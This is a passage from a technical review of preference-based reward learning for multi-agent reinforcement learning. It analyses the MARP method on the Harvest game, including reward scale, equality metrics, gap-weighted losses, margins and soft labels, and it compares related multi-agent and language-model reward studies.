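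A designer can avoid this by starting with outputs close to zero or by dividing each sum by a constant, such as the number of steps. MARP's formula has no divisor. Dividing doesn't change which rankings the model can express, but it changes how large the rewards become. If the model averaged rewards over all 5,000 agent-steps instead of summing them, the two episodes' averages would have to differ by 1 to give a preference probability of 0.73.

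Training on joint episodes also takes more computation per pair. With five agents and 1,000 steps, a batch of 64 pairs requires 640,000 predictions, compared with 128,000 for 64 pairs of single trajectories.

### What the comparisons leave open

Even unlimited comparisons don't determine a unique reward. If all episodes have the same length and number of agents, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount, so their difference and the loss stay the same. The constant also doesn't change how policies rank, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

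The constant matters when an agent's behaviour can end an episode early. Suppose an agent can get a total reward of 5 by finishing at step 200 or 8 by continuing to step 1,000. If the model's rewards are all too low by 0.01 per step, the totals become $5-2=3$ and $8-10=-2$, and the agent learns to finish early. A constant that is too high would make it prolong episodes. Comparisons between episodes of different lengths provide evidence about the constant, but the model may then use length itself as a cue. MARP's version of Harvest avoids the issue because a tagged agent still receives an observation marking the time-out at each step.

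The overall scale of the rewards is also undetermined when the oracle never errs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from noise in the judges. Each judge adds a personal bias to the true value of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the formula. This noise fixes the scale, because if 73% of judges prefer one option, its true value must be higher by 1. A deterministic oracle picks the same option 100% of the time, and the formula reaches 100% only at an infinite difference. If the model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its rewards therefore always lowers the loss. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the preferred episode's reward is higher by 1, 0.13 when it is higher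 by 2, and 0.02 when it is higher by 4.

In practice the scale depends on the learning rate, on when training stops, and on the pairs that the model cannot rank correctly, since larger rewards increase the loss on those pairs. Mu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited and sufficiently varied comparisons, a learned reward approaches the true one up to a constant and a positive scale factor. Their proof assumes that the verdicts have Bradley-Terry noise, but their teachers always prefer the higher score.

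The scale of the predicted rewards also affects the agents. MARP's training adds a bonus for varied actions, and larger rewards make this bonus relatively less important unless the software rescales the rewards. Zhang and colleagues fix both the constant and the scale before training any agents by subtracting the dataset average from the predicted rewards and dividing by the standard deviation.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for chatbots only needs to put responses in the right order, because it is used to pick the best one. Order is not enough in reinforcement learning, because a policy produces a range of episodes and the agents maximise their average reward. Suppose the oracle ranks three episodes as poor, fair and good. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 fit this ranking, and so do scores of 0, 2 and 3. An even chance of the poor or good episode has an average score of 1.5 under both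 sets, which is higher than the fair episode's score in the first set but lower than its score in the second. The ranking is compatible with either choice, even though one may be clearly better on the underlying metric.

Ranked episodes also don't determine when the reward model should assign rewards. Zhang and colleagues point out that spreading a reward over a trajectory and placing it all on the last step produce the same total and hence the same loss. The difference can be large for an agent that discounts later rewards. Suppose overeating at step 300 leaves an empty patch that the agent sees at step 600. A model can attach the penalty to the eating or to the sight of the empty patch and rank the episodes equally well. With MARP's discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty would count for only 5% of its full value to an agent at step 300.

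An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much predicted rewards can differ from the true rewards at each step. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and serve dishes, they standardised both sets of rewards and measured the average squared difference. It was 2.04, about what two unrelated series would give (2). Yet agents trained on the predicted rewards scored about 239, close to the best result in the study. The game rewards agents for serving a dish, but rewarding them for cooking one leads to much the same behaviour. The learned reward doesn't fully account for the score, since the agents were also penalised for departing from the recorded behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues removed that penalty, the score fell to 0.

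### Why equality does not fit into per-step rewards

Some metrics present a harder problem than an open constant or scale. Take two episodes of $T$ steps with two agents, one in which the agents eat 5 apples each and one in which they eat 10 and 0. Equality is 1 in the first episode and 0.5 in the second. Suppose the reward depends only on whether an agent eats an apple, with $u$ for a step with an apple and $v$ for a step without. Then both episodes get the same total,

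$$10u+(2T-10)v.$$

The probability is 0.5 whatever the values of $u$ and $v$, so joint-episode training learns nothing from the pair. Local-trajectory training does no better, because comparing 5 apples with 10 favors a negative value for apples, comparing 5 with 0 favors a positive one, and the combined loss is lowest when the value is zero.

The same argument applies to any reward computed from one agent's observation and action. Two episodes in which the same observation-action pairs occur equally often, across all agents, get the same total regardless of which agent ate what. The model can therefore distinguish equal from unequal episodes only through some cue in the observations or actions that tends to accompany inequality. For example, agents that take all the food may fire the beam often or eat with no other agent in view.

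Such cues can work for a while. If tagging causes most of the inequality, a penalty for using the beam makes the harvest more equal. Once the tagging stops, any remaining inequality has another cause, such as one agent finding apples faster, and the penalty no longer helps. Caftory and colleagues found that equality stayed high when they trained on efficiency times equality, and they conclude that the model learned "a group-level notion of equality". A model that had learned only a useful cue could produce the same result, and the network's inputs make that explanation more likely.

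Adding each agent's apple count to its observation would help but not solve the problem. The model could then give less reward for each additional apple. If an agent's total reward for $k$ apples were $\sqrt{k}$, the returns (5, 5) would score 4.47 and (10, 0) only 3.16. But no function $g(k)$ of an agent's own count ranks all episodes by equality. Ranking by equality puts (1, 1) and (2, 2) above (5, 6), which requires $g(1)+g(2)>g(5)+g(6)$. It also puts (5, 5) and (6, 6) above (1, 2), which requires the opposite inequality.

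Even a reward that takes in everything all agents see and do at a given step is not enough. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a preference over whole histories can take the form of a sum of per-step rewards. Besides the standard axioms of rational choice, it must satisfy a condition on what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different histories. If $U$ measures how good a history is, the condition amounts to

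$$U(t\cdot h_1)-U(t\cdot h_2)=\gamma(t)\,\big(U(h_1)-U(h_2)\big),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on $t$. An extra step at the beginning may shrink the difference between two histories but may not create one.

Equality violates this condition. Let $h_1$ end with returns of (4, 5) and $h_2$ with (5, 4), so that both have an equality of 0.94. If we add a step to the start of both in which the first agent eats an apple, the returns become (5, 5) and (6, 4), with equality of 1 and 0.9. The left-hand side of the condition is then 0.1, but the right-hand side is 0 for every discount.

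Bowling and colleagues note that if the reward can depend on the whole history, setting it to the change in $U$ at every step always reproduces the goal. For equality, the running tallies of all agents are enough history. A designer who wants this goal should therefore include those tallies in the reward model's input, at least during training, though MARP hasn't tested this.

### Models with a wider view

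Several other methods give the reward model more context. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, introduced MAPT, which learns from preferences about the whole team's play. It chains together Transformers, networks whose output for one step can depend on other steps, to capture both the order of events and the interactions between agents. The reward for an action can therefore depend on what happened earlier and on what teammates were doing.

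In principle, such a model could track what each agent has eaten. But Zhu and colleagues tested it on cooperative games, where they report that the recovered rewards closely resembled those written by experts. Those games already have a per-step reward to recover, so recovering it doesn't show that the model could learn to reward equality. A reward that depends on other agents' histories is also harder for an agent to learn from, because two situations that look identical to the agent may have different rewards.

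*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that produces two kinds of reward from preferences, one for the team and one for each agent. The team reward trains a central critic, which estimates how well the group is doing, and the individual rewards train the agents' policies. This approach outperformed existing methods in simulated robotics and in a version of the combat game StarCraft. MARP has no central critic and gives each agent only its own predicted reward.

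Another option is to collect more detailed labels. Kang et al. (2024), in *DPM*, combine preferences between trajectories with preferences about individual agents' contributions, use language models to supply them, and report large gains in StarCraft. The extra labels address the problem of agent 3 in the example above, whose greedy trajectory inherited a good label. But a person or model then has to judge each agent's contribution, which is difficult in Harvest because the damage from eating an apple appears much later.

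### A separate teacher for each agent

MAGPIE, the method of Mu and colleagues, makes the most extensive use of individual labels. Each agent has its own teacher and its own reward model, which takes the full state and the actions of all agents as input. In every round of feedback, each teacher judges 300 pairs of segments, which are 3 to 20 steps long instead of complete episodes. MAGPIE trains the whole team on the sum of the agents' predicted rewards. An extra term in the loss penalises a reward model when the segment its teacher prefers has a lower total for the team than the other segment.

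MAGPIE's results were close to those of the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, across five runs on each of four tasks. In three of the tasks, agents move to landmarks or guide one another there. The fourth is a simulated phone factory with one agent for each of three production stages. MAGPIE did slightly worse in the task where three identical agents spread out over three landmarks, but its results remained close when that task had six agents. Training took 15.44 hours with MAGPIE and 15.38 hours without it.

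The teachers in these experiments were handwritten rules. In the factory, for example, the rule for the assembly stage rewarded local efficiency and finished phones, and penalised overflowing buffers at that stage and the next. These rules already specified how each agent contributes to the team's success, which is the credit assignment that MARP tries to learn. The results show that reward models can reproduce such rules well enough to train a team, but they do not show that the models can infer the rules from a group score.

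MAGPIE's theory fits Harvest poorly. It proves that the policies reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. The proof assumes that whenever a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour, the team's true return rises, and that any losses to other agents are smaller than the agent's own gain. The greedy harvester in the first section breaks the second assumption if its teacher judges it by its own harvest, because the other agents lost more than it gained.

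By the same theory, if each of $n$ reward models is off by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, no agent can gain more than $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in true reward by leaving the equilibrium computed from the learned rewards. With five agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and errors of up to 0.001, the bound is 1. This is a worst case, but it shows why tiny errors per step don't guarantee good policies in long games.

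### Smoothing rewards over time

The pairwise loss does not depend on when reward is given within an episode, so a network may put most of the reward on a few steps. Zhang and colleagues saw such spikes in their experiments and argue that agents learn more slowly from them. They also warn that, because expert teams often open with recognisable moves, a reward model can separate good play from bad by rewarding those moves instead of what comes after.

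Their remedy adds a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring steps:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=L_{\text{pairs}}+\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h}\big(\hat r_h-\hat r_{h+1}\big)^2\right].$$

Here $L_{\text{pairs}}$ is the pairwise loss, $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Dividing by the variance stops the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking all its rewards.

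Zhang and colleagues compared agents trained with and without smoothing, using ten random seeds per task. Higher scores are better.

| Task | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Spread: agents cover landmarks | −22.21 | −20.82 |
| Reference: agents tell each other their targets | −21.86 | −18.89 |
| Tag: three agents chase a fourth | 30.77 | 28.88 |
| Overcooked: two agents prepare dishes | 240 | 238.89 |

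Smoothing helped in two tasks, Spread and Reference, and made little difference or did slight harm in the others. In Tag, the true reward comes only at the moment of a catch, so a smooth reward describes it poorly. At $\alpha=1$, the default for the first three tasks, the model predicted the preferences slightly worse in all three than it did without smoothing. The better agents in Spread and Reference therefore came from reward models that fit the data slightly worse.

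Harvest probably resembles Tag in this respect. Eating the last apple in a patch takes one step and does lasting damage, and smoothing would spread the penalty over the harmless steps around it. Caftory and colleagues say that judging whole episodes works less well for short or rare acts with large social effects. Nobody has tested smoothing with their method.

### Which episodes the data must contain

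The choice of episodes limits what can be learned from them, whichever loss is used. With a single agent, examples of good behaviour can be enough to learn a good policy, provided the learning algorithm penalises actions it has no data on. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is not true for groups. Their proof uses a pair of two-player games in which the row player tries to maximise the payoff and the column player tries to minimise it.

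| Row player | Column player | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| $b_1$ | $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | no |
| $b_2$ | $a_1$ | 0 | 1 | no |
| $b_2$ | $a_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The equilibrium is $(b_1,a_1)$ in game 1 and $(b_2,a_2)$ in game 2. The data include both outcomes, but since the payoff is always 0.5, the data look the same in both games. Suppose the row player chooses $b_2$ with probability $p$ and the column player chooses $a_2$ with probability $q$. By switching to their best replies, the players could gain a total of $0.5(p+q)$ in game 1 and $0.5(2-p-q)$ in game 2. These amounts add up to 1, so in at least one game the players are at least 0.5 away from equilibrium, however many comparisons they have.

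The data lack episodes in which one player deviates while the other keeps the same policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium can be found if the data cover all such one-player deviations from an equilibrium, a condition they call unilateral coverage. This is much less demanding than covering every combination of policies. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and its algorithm is too slow for practical use.

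Tests of the idea used a simpler algorithm and four datasets of equal size. The datasets combined play by expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, weak teams, and agents acting at random. A noisy simulated judge supplied the preferences.

| Dataset | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of all four | −18.89 | 238.9 |
| Half expert, a quarter with one weaker member, a quarter random | −18.80 | 221.8 |
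| Three quarters expert, a quarter random | −18.80 | 35.3 |
| All expert | −28.97 | 3.4 |

The Overcooked results support the theory. Replacing some of the expert episodes with episodes from teams that had one weaker member raised the average score from 35 to 222, although results varied widely between runs. In Reference, the improvement came entirely from adding random play to the expert data, and one-player deviations added nothing. In Spread, all four datasets gave similar results, and in Tag, the share of expert play mattered more than variety. Expert data alone is a poor basis for a reward model because it contains few contrasts between good and bad behaviour.

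These tasks were cooperative, and the theorem concerns an equilibrium among the players rather than a designer's social metric, so applying the result to Harvest is an inference. If every stored episode comes from a group that is uniformly greedy or uniformly restrained, the reward model has no examples of one greedy agent among restrained ones, which is when greed benefits an agent most. A designer could add such episodes by replacing one trained agent at a time with an agent from an earlier, greedier stage of training.

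## Weighting comparisons by the size of the performance gap

The oracle reports which of two episodes scored higher on the social metric, but not by how much. The unweighted loss therefore gives the same weight to a comparison between groups whose harvests differ by one apple as to one where they differ by a hundred. The oracle has already computed both scores, so the performance gap is available without further evaluation.

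One reason to weight comparisons by the size of the gap is that narrow wins are often luck. Suppose the difference in long-run average harvest between two groups follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 apples, and chance adds normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation to the difference observed in any one pair of episodes. Then a group that wins by 1 apple is the better group only 53% of the time, compared with 76% for a win by 10 apples and 98% for a win by 30. The unweighted loss gives all three comparisons the same influence. Large gaps also tend to mark the outcomes a designer cares most about, such as the collapse of the orchard.

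### How MARP sets the weights

Caftory and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with its gap. If $g_i$ is the gap of pair $i$, and $\bar g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps in the batch, then

$$z_i=\frac{g_i-\bar g}{\sigma_g},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The first formula standardises the gaps. The second is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Caftory and colleagues describe the result as making each pair's contribution "proportional" to its gap, but a softmax does something else. Take a batch of three pairs with gaps of 1, 2 and 6, which have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16:

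| Gap | Standardised gap | Exponential | MARP's weight | Proportional weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 | 0.40 | 0.079 | 0.111 |
| 2 | −0.46 | 0.63 | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| 6 | 1.39 | 4.01 | 0.796 | 0.667 |

With proportional weights, doubling the gap doubles the weight. With the softmax, each additional standard deviation multiplies the weight by 2.72. The softmax weight therefore grows by a larger percentage than the proportional weight when the gap exceeds one standard deviation, and by a smaller percentage when the gap is below it. For example, increasing the gap from 2 to 6 multiplies MARP's weight by 6.4, compared with 3 under proportional weighting, while increasing it from 1 to 2 multiplies the weight by 1.6, compared with 2.

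A weight proportional to the gap falls to zero as the gap does, but MARP's softmax weight does not. If the metric is normally distributed across episodes, a pair with almost no gap still gets about 13% of the average weight in a large batch, so MARP reduces the influence of lucky wins but does not eliminate it.

### Weights settle conflicts between pairs

If the reward model can rank every pair correctly, it can do so under any positive weights, and the weights affect only how fast it learns each pair. They have a lasting effect when no choice of parameters fits all the pairs. This is probably common in MARP, because the reward network receives only one agent's view at a time as input, and many differences between episodes have causes outside that view.

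Suppose the model can adjust only a penalty $k$ for firing the beam, and that in each of the three pairs above, one episode contains one more shot than the other. The better episode has fewer shots in the pair with a gap of 6, but more shots in the other two pairs. Its predicted total is therefore $k$ higher than the worse episode's in the large-gap pair and $k$ lower in the others.

Without weights, the two narrow wins together count for more than the clear one. The total loss is lowest at $k=-0.69$, so the model rewards agents for firing. With MARP's weights, the large-gap pair has about 80% of the influence, and the minimum moves to $k=1.36$, which penalizes firing. This is an improvement if shooting ruined the harvest, but if the orchard collapsed for some unrelated reason, the weights made a coincidence more influential.

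The weights do not set a target for the difference in predicted reward. With or without them, the loss on a pair that the model can fit keeps falling as the winner's predicted lead grows, so a fully trained model could predict a difference of 5 for both a win by one apple and a win by a hundred. In practice training stops early, when pairs with large weights will often have larger predicted differences, but these differences do not follow the weights closely enough for agents to learn which risks are worth taking.

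A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence throughout training. If the model already assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label on the pair with a gap of 6, that pair's push on the rewards is only $0.796\times0.01=0.008$. The two pairs with smaller gaps have pushes of 0.04 and 0.06 if the model still assigns their labels a probability of 0.5. Pairs with large gaps therefore tend to shape the reward early in training, while pairs with small gaps refine it later and can also make it fit differences that arose by chance.

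Gap weights don't correct the wrong labels that come from training on local trajectories. A greedy agent's trajectory from a much better episode is a misleading example, and the large gap between episodes gives it a large weight.

### The spacing of the metric starts to matter

An unweighted oracle uses only the order of the scores, so replacing total harvest with its logarithm or its square changes nothing. With gap weights, the spacing between scores matters too. Standardising cancels simple changes of unit, such as counting apples per step instead of per episode, but it doesn't cancel a logarithm:

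| Harvests compared | Gap in apples | Weight | Gap in logarithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 110 and 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 300 and 200 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Both versions of the metric rank the harvests identically, but the weight of the comparison between two poor harvests rises from 0.10 to 0.72. Nash welfare has the same problem, since the product of the agents' returns, its root and its logarithm all rank episodes identically but produce different gaps. A designer who uses gap weights rather than rankings alone therefore has to decide whether an improvement from 10 to 20 apples matters more than one from 100 to 110.

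### Near-ties and outliers

MARP appears to standardise the gaps within each batch, so a gap's weight depends on its size relative to the other gaps in the batch. In a twelve-agent game, where one hit with the beam lowers peace by about 0.002, pairs that differ by 1, 2 and 6 hits have gaps of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.012. These gaps get the same weights as gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 would. Since the weights add up to 1 in every batch, a batch of near-ties also trains the reward model as much as a batch of clear wins.

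This is most likely to happen late in training, when the agents behave consistently and most differences between episodes are due to chance. MARP's store of up to 5,000 past episodes probably delays the problem, because a batch can still pair a recent episode with a much older, worse one. If all the gaps in a batch are equal, their standard deviation is zero, so an implementation needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

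Outliers cause the opposite problem. If a MARP batch of 64 pairs has 21 gaps of 1, 21 of 2, 21 of 3, and one of 10, the pair with the largest gap gets 87% of the weight, compared with 7% under proportional weighting. If 63 gaps are equal and one is slightly larger, that pair gets 98% of the weight no matter how small the difference, because the formula measures its gap relative to a spread that this pair alone creates.

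An outlier pair may be informative, since a collapsed orchard next to a healthy one is the clearest contrast in the data. But the two episodes also differ in many accidental ways, and the other 63 pairs have too little weight to cancel out much of that noise. The next batch will usually have a different outlier, so the reward model may change erratically between updates.

Capping the standardised gap at 2 would limit the influence of any single pair. Dividing the standardised gaps by 2 before the softmax is gentler, and gives weights of 0.18, 0.23 and 0.58 in the original example. Neither change reduces the total weight of a batch of near-ties. To reduce that weight, the designer could divide each gap by a fixed reference, such as the average gap early in training, and use the result directly as the weight. A simpler option is to discard pairs whose gap is smaller than the usual variation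 between repeated runs of the same policies. Caftory and colleagues report no tests of such changes.

### Margins and soft labels

Instead of changing how much a pair counts, a designer can use its gap to set a target for the difference in predicted reward. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's predicted total minus the loser's, $g$ the gap, and $P$ the Bradley-Terry probability of the verdict. The main options are

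$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\,g-\Delta),\qquad L_{\text{margin}}=\log\left(1+e^{-(\Delta-g)}\right),$$

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-p\log P-(1-p)\log(1-P).$$

The hinge loss is zero once the winner's predicted score exceeds the loser's by at least the gap $g$. The logistic margin loss is a smooth version that never reaches zero. The soft-label loss replaces the label of 1 with a probability $p$ that rises with the gap. If $p$ is the logistic function of $g$, gaps of 1, 2 and 6 give soft labels of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.998.

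The table below shows each loss applied to the same three pairs. The middle columns give the push on $\Delta$ when the model puts every winner ahead by 3. A negative push shrinks the lead. MARP's weights are multiplied by 3 so that they average 1, which makes the weighted loss comparable with the others. The last column gives the best penalty $k$ in the beam example.

| Loss | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 6 | Lead after long training | Beam penalty |
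|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | keeps growing | −0.69 |
| MARP's weights | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | keeps growing | 1.36 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 1 | at least the gap | −2 to −1 |
| Logistic margin | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.95 | keeps growing | −1.50 |
| Soft label | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.04 | equal to the gap | −0.15 |

The fifth column describes pairs that the model can fit separately. For these pairs, the preferred outcome's lead can stop growing only under the hinge and soft-label losses, and only soft labels also reduce a lead that is too large. Soft labels therefore determine the scale of the rewards, which is undetermined when every label is treated as certain.

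In the beam example, where the pairs conflict, margins and soft labels all fail to put the large gap first. A pair's push under either margin loss can never exceed 1, however large its gap, so two narrow wins can still outvote one clear win. Soft labels come closer to a draw. Their loss is equal to

$$(2p-1)\,(-\log P)+(1-p)\,\big[-\log P-\log(1-P)\big],$$

where the first part is the ordinary loss with a weight of $2p-1$ and the second is smallest when the model predicts a tie. Soft labels thus lower the weight of near-ties, to 0.46 for a gap of 1, but never raise the weight of a clear win above 1. They suit gaps whose main message is how reliable the verdict is. The chances of 53%, 76% and 98% calculated at the start of this section would be natural soft labels.

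*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) gives a single-robot example where targets matter. The robot crosses a small grid that has harmless squares, bad orange squares and slightly worse red ones. An expert ranks three routes: one that avoids all the bad squares, one through orange, and one through red. Even with all three comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model doesn't learn that the step from good to bad is bigger than the step from bad to slightly worse. So the expert also states that the first difference is about twice the second, and Papadimitriou and Brown tune a margin inside the logistic function until the learned rewards match. They add that weighting the comparisons may not solve this problem either, which fits the analysis above.

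Unlike MARP's weights, margins depend on the metric's units, because they compare the performance gap directly with a sum of predicted rewards. Measuring efficiency in apples per episode instead of apples per step makes every margin 1,000 times larger in a 1,000-step game. The designer therefore has to choose a conversion factor, and a poor choice makes the margins either negligible or impossible to satisfy.

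*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) suggests a way to avoid this problem for language models. It uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and takes the predicted reward difference of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one, so the margin is always in the reward model's units. A metric-based oracle could supply these judgments without extra labeling by comparing the two performance gaps.

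### The margin in the resilience study

The resilience study is the closest thing to a test of margins with a social metric. A version of it with another title, *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), fits rewards with three losses: the hinge loss with a fixed margin of 1, the hinge loss with a margin equal to the difference in resilience, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss. It combines each loss with three ways of choosing pairs (at random, from neighbours in the ranking, or a mixture of the two) and three kinds of reward function, giving 27 configurations.

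The two margins can lead to very different rewards, especially for neighbouring pairs. If 500 episodes had resilience scores spread between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours would be about 0.002. With gap-sized margins, a difference of 0.002 in total episode reward would bring the loss on a typical neighbouring pair to zero. With the fixed margin, the same pair would need a difference of 1, the same as for the best and worst episodes. The fixed margin therefore makes the model exaggerate small differences, while the gap-sized margin makes neighbouring pairs nearly useless as training data.

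Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues selected a configuration called "MPL-M1 Hybrid" as the best. MPL stands for margin-based preference learning, and "hybrid" means that agents also received their own apple rewards. The main text never defines M1, which could mean a margin of 1 or the first item in a numbered list of variants. The result therefore can't count as evidence for or against margins based on the size of the performance gap.

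The study suggests that some kind of margin may help. Several configurations with the Bradley-Terry loss produced groups that were highly resilient but too cautious, and they harvested little. One possible reason, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues do not test, is the scale of the learned reward. In a hybrid, the designer adds this reward to the reward for apples, so its size determines the balance between the two. A margin ties that size to a known number, whereas under the Bradley-Terry loss with error-free verdicts it depends on the details of training.

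### Evidence from language models

Researchers have compared these losses most directly on chatbots. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on 6,766 pairs of responses. Annotators marked the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better, which counted as a strength of 1, 2 or 3. The unweighted loss ignored the strength, the margin loss used it as a margin inside the logistic function, and the scaled loss multiplied each pair's loss by it, much as MARP multiplies by its gap weights.

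They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses a higher score. The scores are percentages averaged over its four categories.

| Starting point | Unweighted | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| A model already trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

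Scaling performed best from both starting points, beating the unweighted loss by 1.2 and 1.0 points. Starting from the general language model, it did better on hard chat questions (83.5 vs. 80.3) and safety (93.2 vs. 90.5), but worse on mathematics and code (96.0 vs. 97.9).

Wang and colleagues explain why margins gave weaker results by comparing losses on individual pairs. When people strongly prefer a response and the model puts it ahead by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They argue that such a high loss on a correctly ranked pair can move the model away from correct predictions. When the model puts the wrong response ahead by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. They also expect annotators to make more mistakes on slight preferences, and scaling gives those pairs less weight. Similarly, luck is more likely to decide which of two episodes wins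 when the gap is narrow.

The gains are small and imprecisely measured, because Wang and colleagues report only one score for each loss and used RewardBench itself to pick the best learning rate and saved version of each model. Data selection mattered about as much as scaling. When they put back the tenth of tasks on which annotators disagreed most, the score of the best scaled model in the table fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

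The differences almost disappeared when they trained chatbots directly on the comparisons, using versions of the three losses that need no separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test with 500 hard questions, the chatbots scored 52.8 with the unweighted loss, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with scaling, each with an uncertainty of roughly 3 points. A better reward model may have a different effect in Harvest, but these results are a reason not to judge a loss only by how well a model trained with it predicts preferences.

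MARP's weights also vary much more than those in this experiment, where scaling gave the strongest preference three times the weight of the weakest. In the batch of 64 with a single gap of 10, MARP gives the largest gap more than 1,000 times the weight of the smallest.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that applying a margin to all the training data improved its reward models. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, a margin alone helped only a little, because those pairs already differed clearly. Soft labels helped there by keeping the loss from falling too fast, and combining them with margins worked best. These results suggest a risk for MARP, which concentrates its weight on the easiest pairs and labels them with full certainty.

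### Learning the thresholds instead of choosing them

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call margins, scaling and soft labels "ad-hoc". They object that none of these methods models how people choose between "slightly better" and "much better", and that someone has to pick the numbers by hand. For example, users of soft labels have assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four strengths of preference. These probabilities imply reward differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, which have no particular justification.

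Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the line of possible reward differences into intervals, one for each level of preference, and learns the boundaries $\zeta_k$ together with the rewards. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is the first response's score minus the second's, the probability that a judge prefers the first response at level $k$ is

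$$P(k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s).$$

With boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a reward difference of 2 gives "better" a probability of 0.35, "much better" 0.27 and "slightly better" 0.20. The remaining 0.18 goes to a tie or a preference for the other response. If the model fits every pair, this loss keeps falling as the rewards and boundaries grow, just as the Bradley-Terry loss does when verdicts are treated as certain. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large boundaries.

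They tested the method with three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Averaging each method's overall scores across the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned boundaries, equal in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Learned boundaries had the best averages, but only by 1.7 and 1.0 points over the next-best method, and came first in 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. Scaling did better than margins on one benchmark and worse on the other. The ranking of the simpler methods therefore seems to depend on the model and the data, so scaling's advantage in the HelpSteer2-Preference results may not generalize.

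Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with the unweighted Bradley-Terry loss in one setting. With their method, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average reward difference on the wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is convincing, but the 87% is harder to interpret. The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the scale of the rewards, while the penalty on large boundaries tends to keep them small, so part of the improvement may only reflect smaller rewards overall. Dividing each model's average difference on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical reward difference would settle this.

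The method also worked well with inaccurate preference strengths. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. Rough preference strengths may therefore be nearly as useful as exact ones. To apply the method to Harvest, a designer could sort the gaps into a few levels, such as small, medium and large. An outlier would then count only as a large gap. The levels would still depend on the spacing of the metric. The objection about human judgment is weaker here because a formula produces the gap.

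*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward itself by having the model give each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The model then computes the chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's. Training can also use labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, which partly indicate the size of the gap as well as the order. Adding those labels changed the average score over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and 0.7 points, depending on model size. The paper does not compare its method with gap scaling, so it provides little evidence about MARP's choice of weights.

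### The missing control

Caftory and colleagues used gap weights in both joint-episode and local-trajectory training and reported no run with equal weights. Their results therefore show that MARP can work with the weights, but not whether the weights help. The language-model experiments used much milder weights and human labels, and their results suggest that weighting improves preference prediction by about one percentage point.

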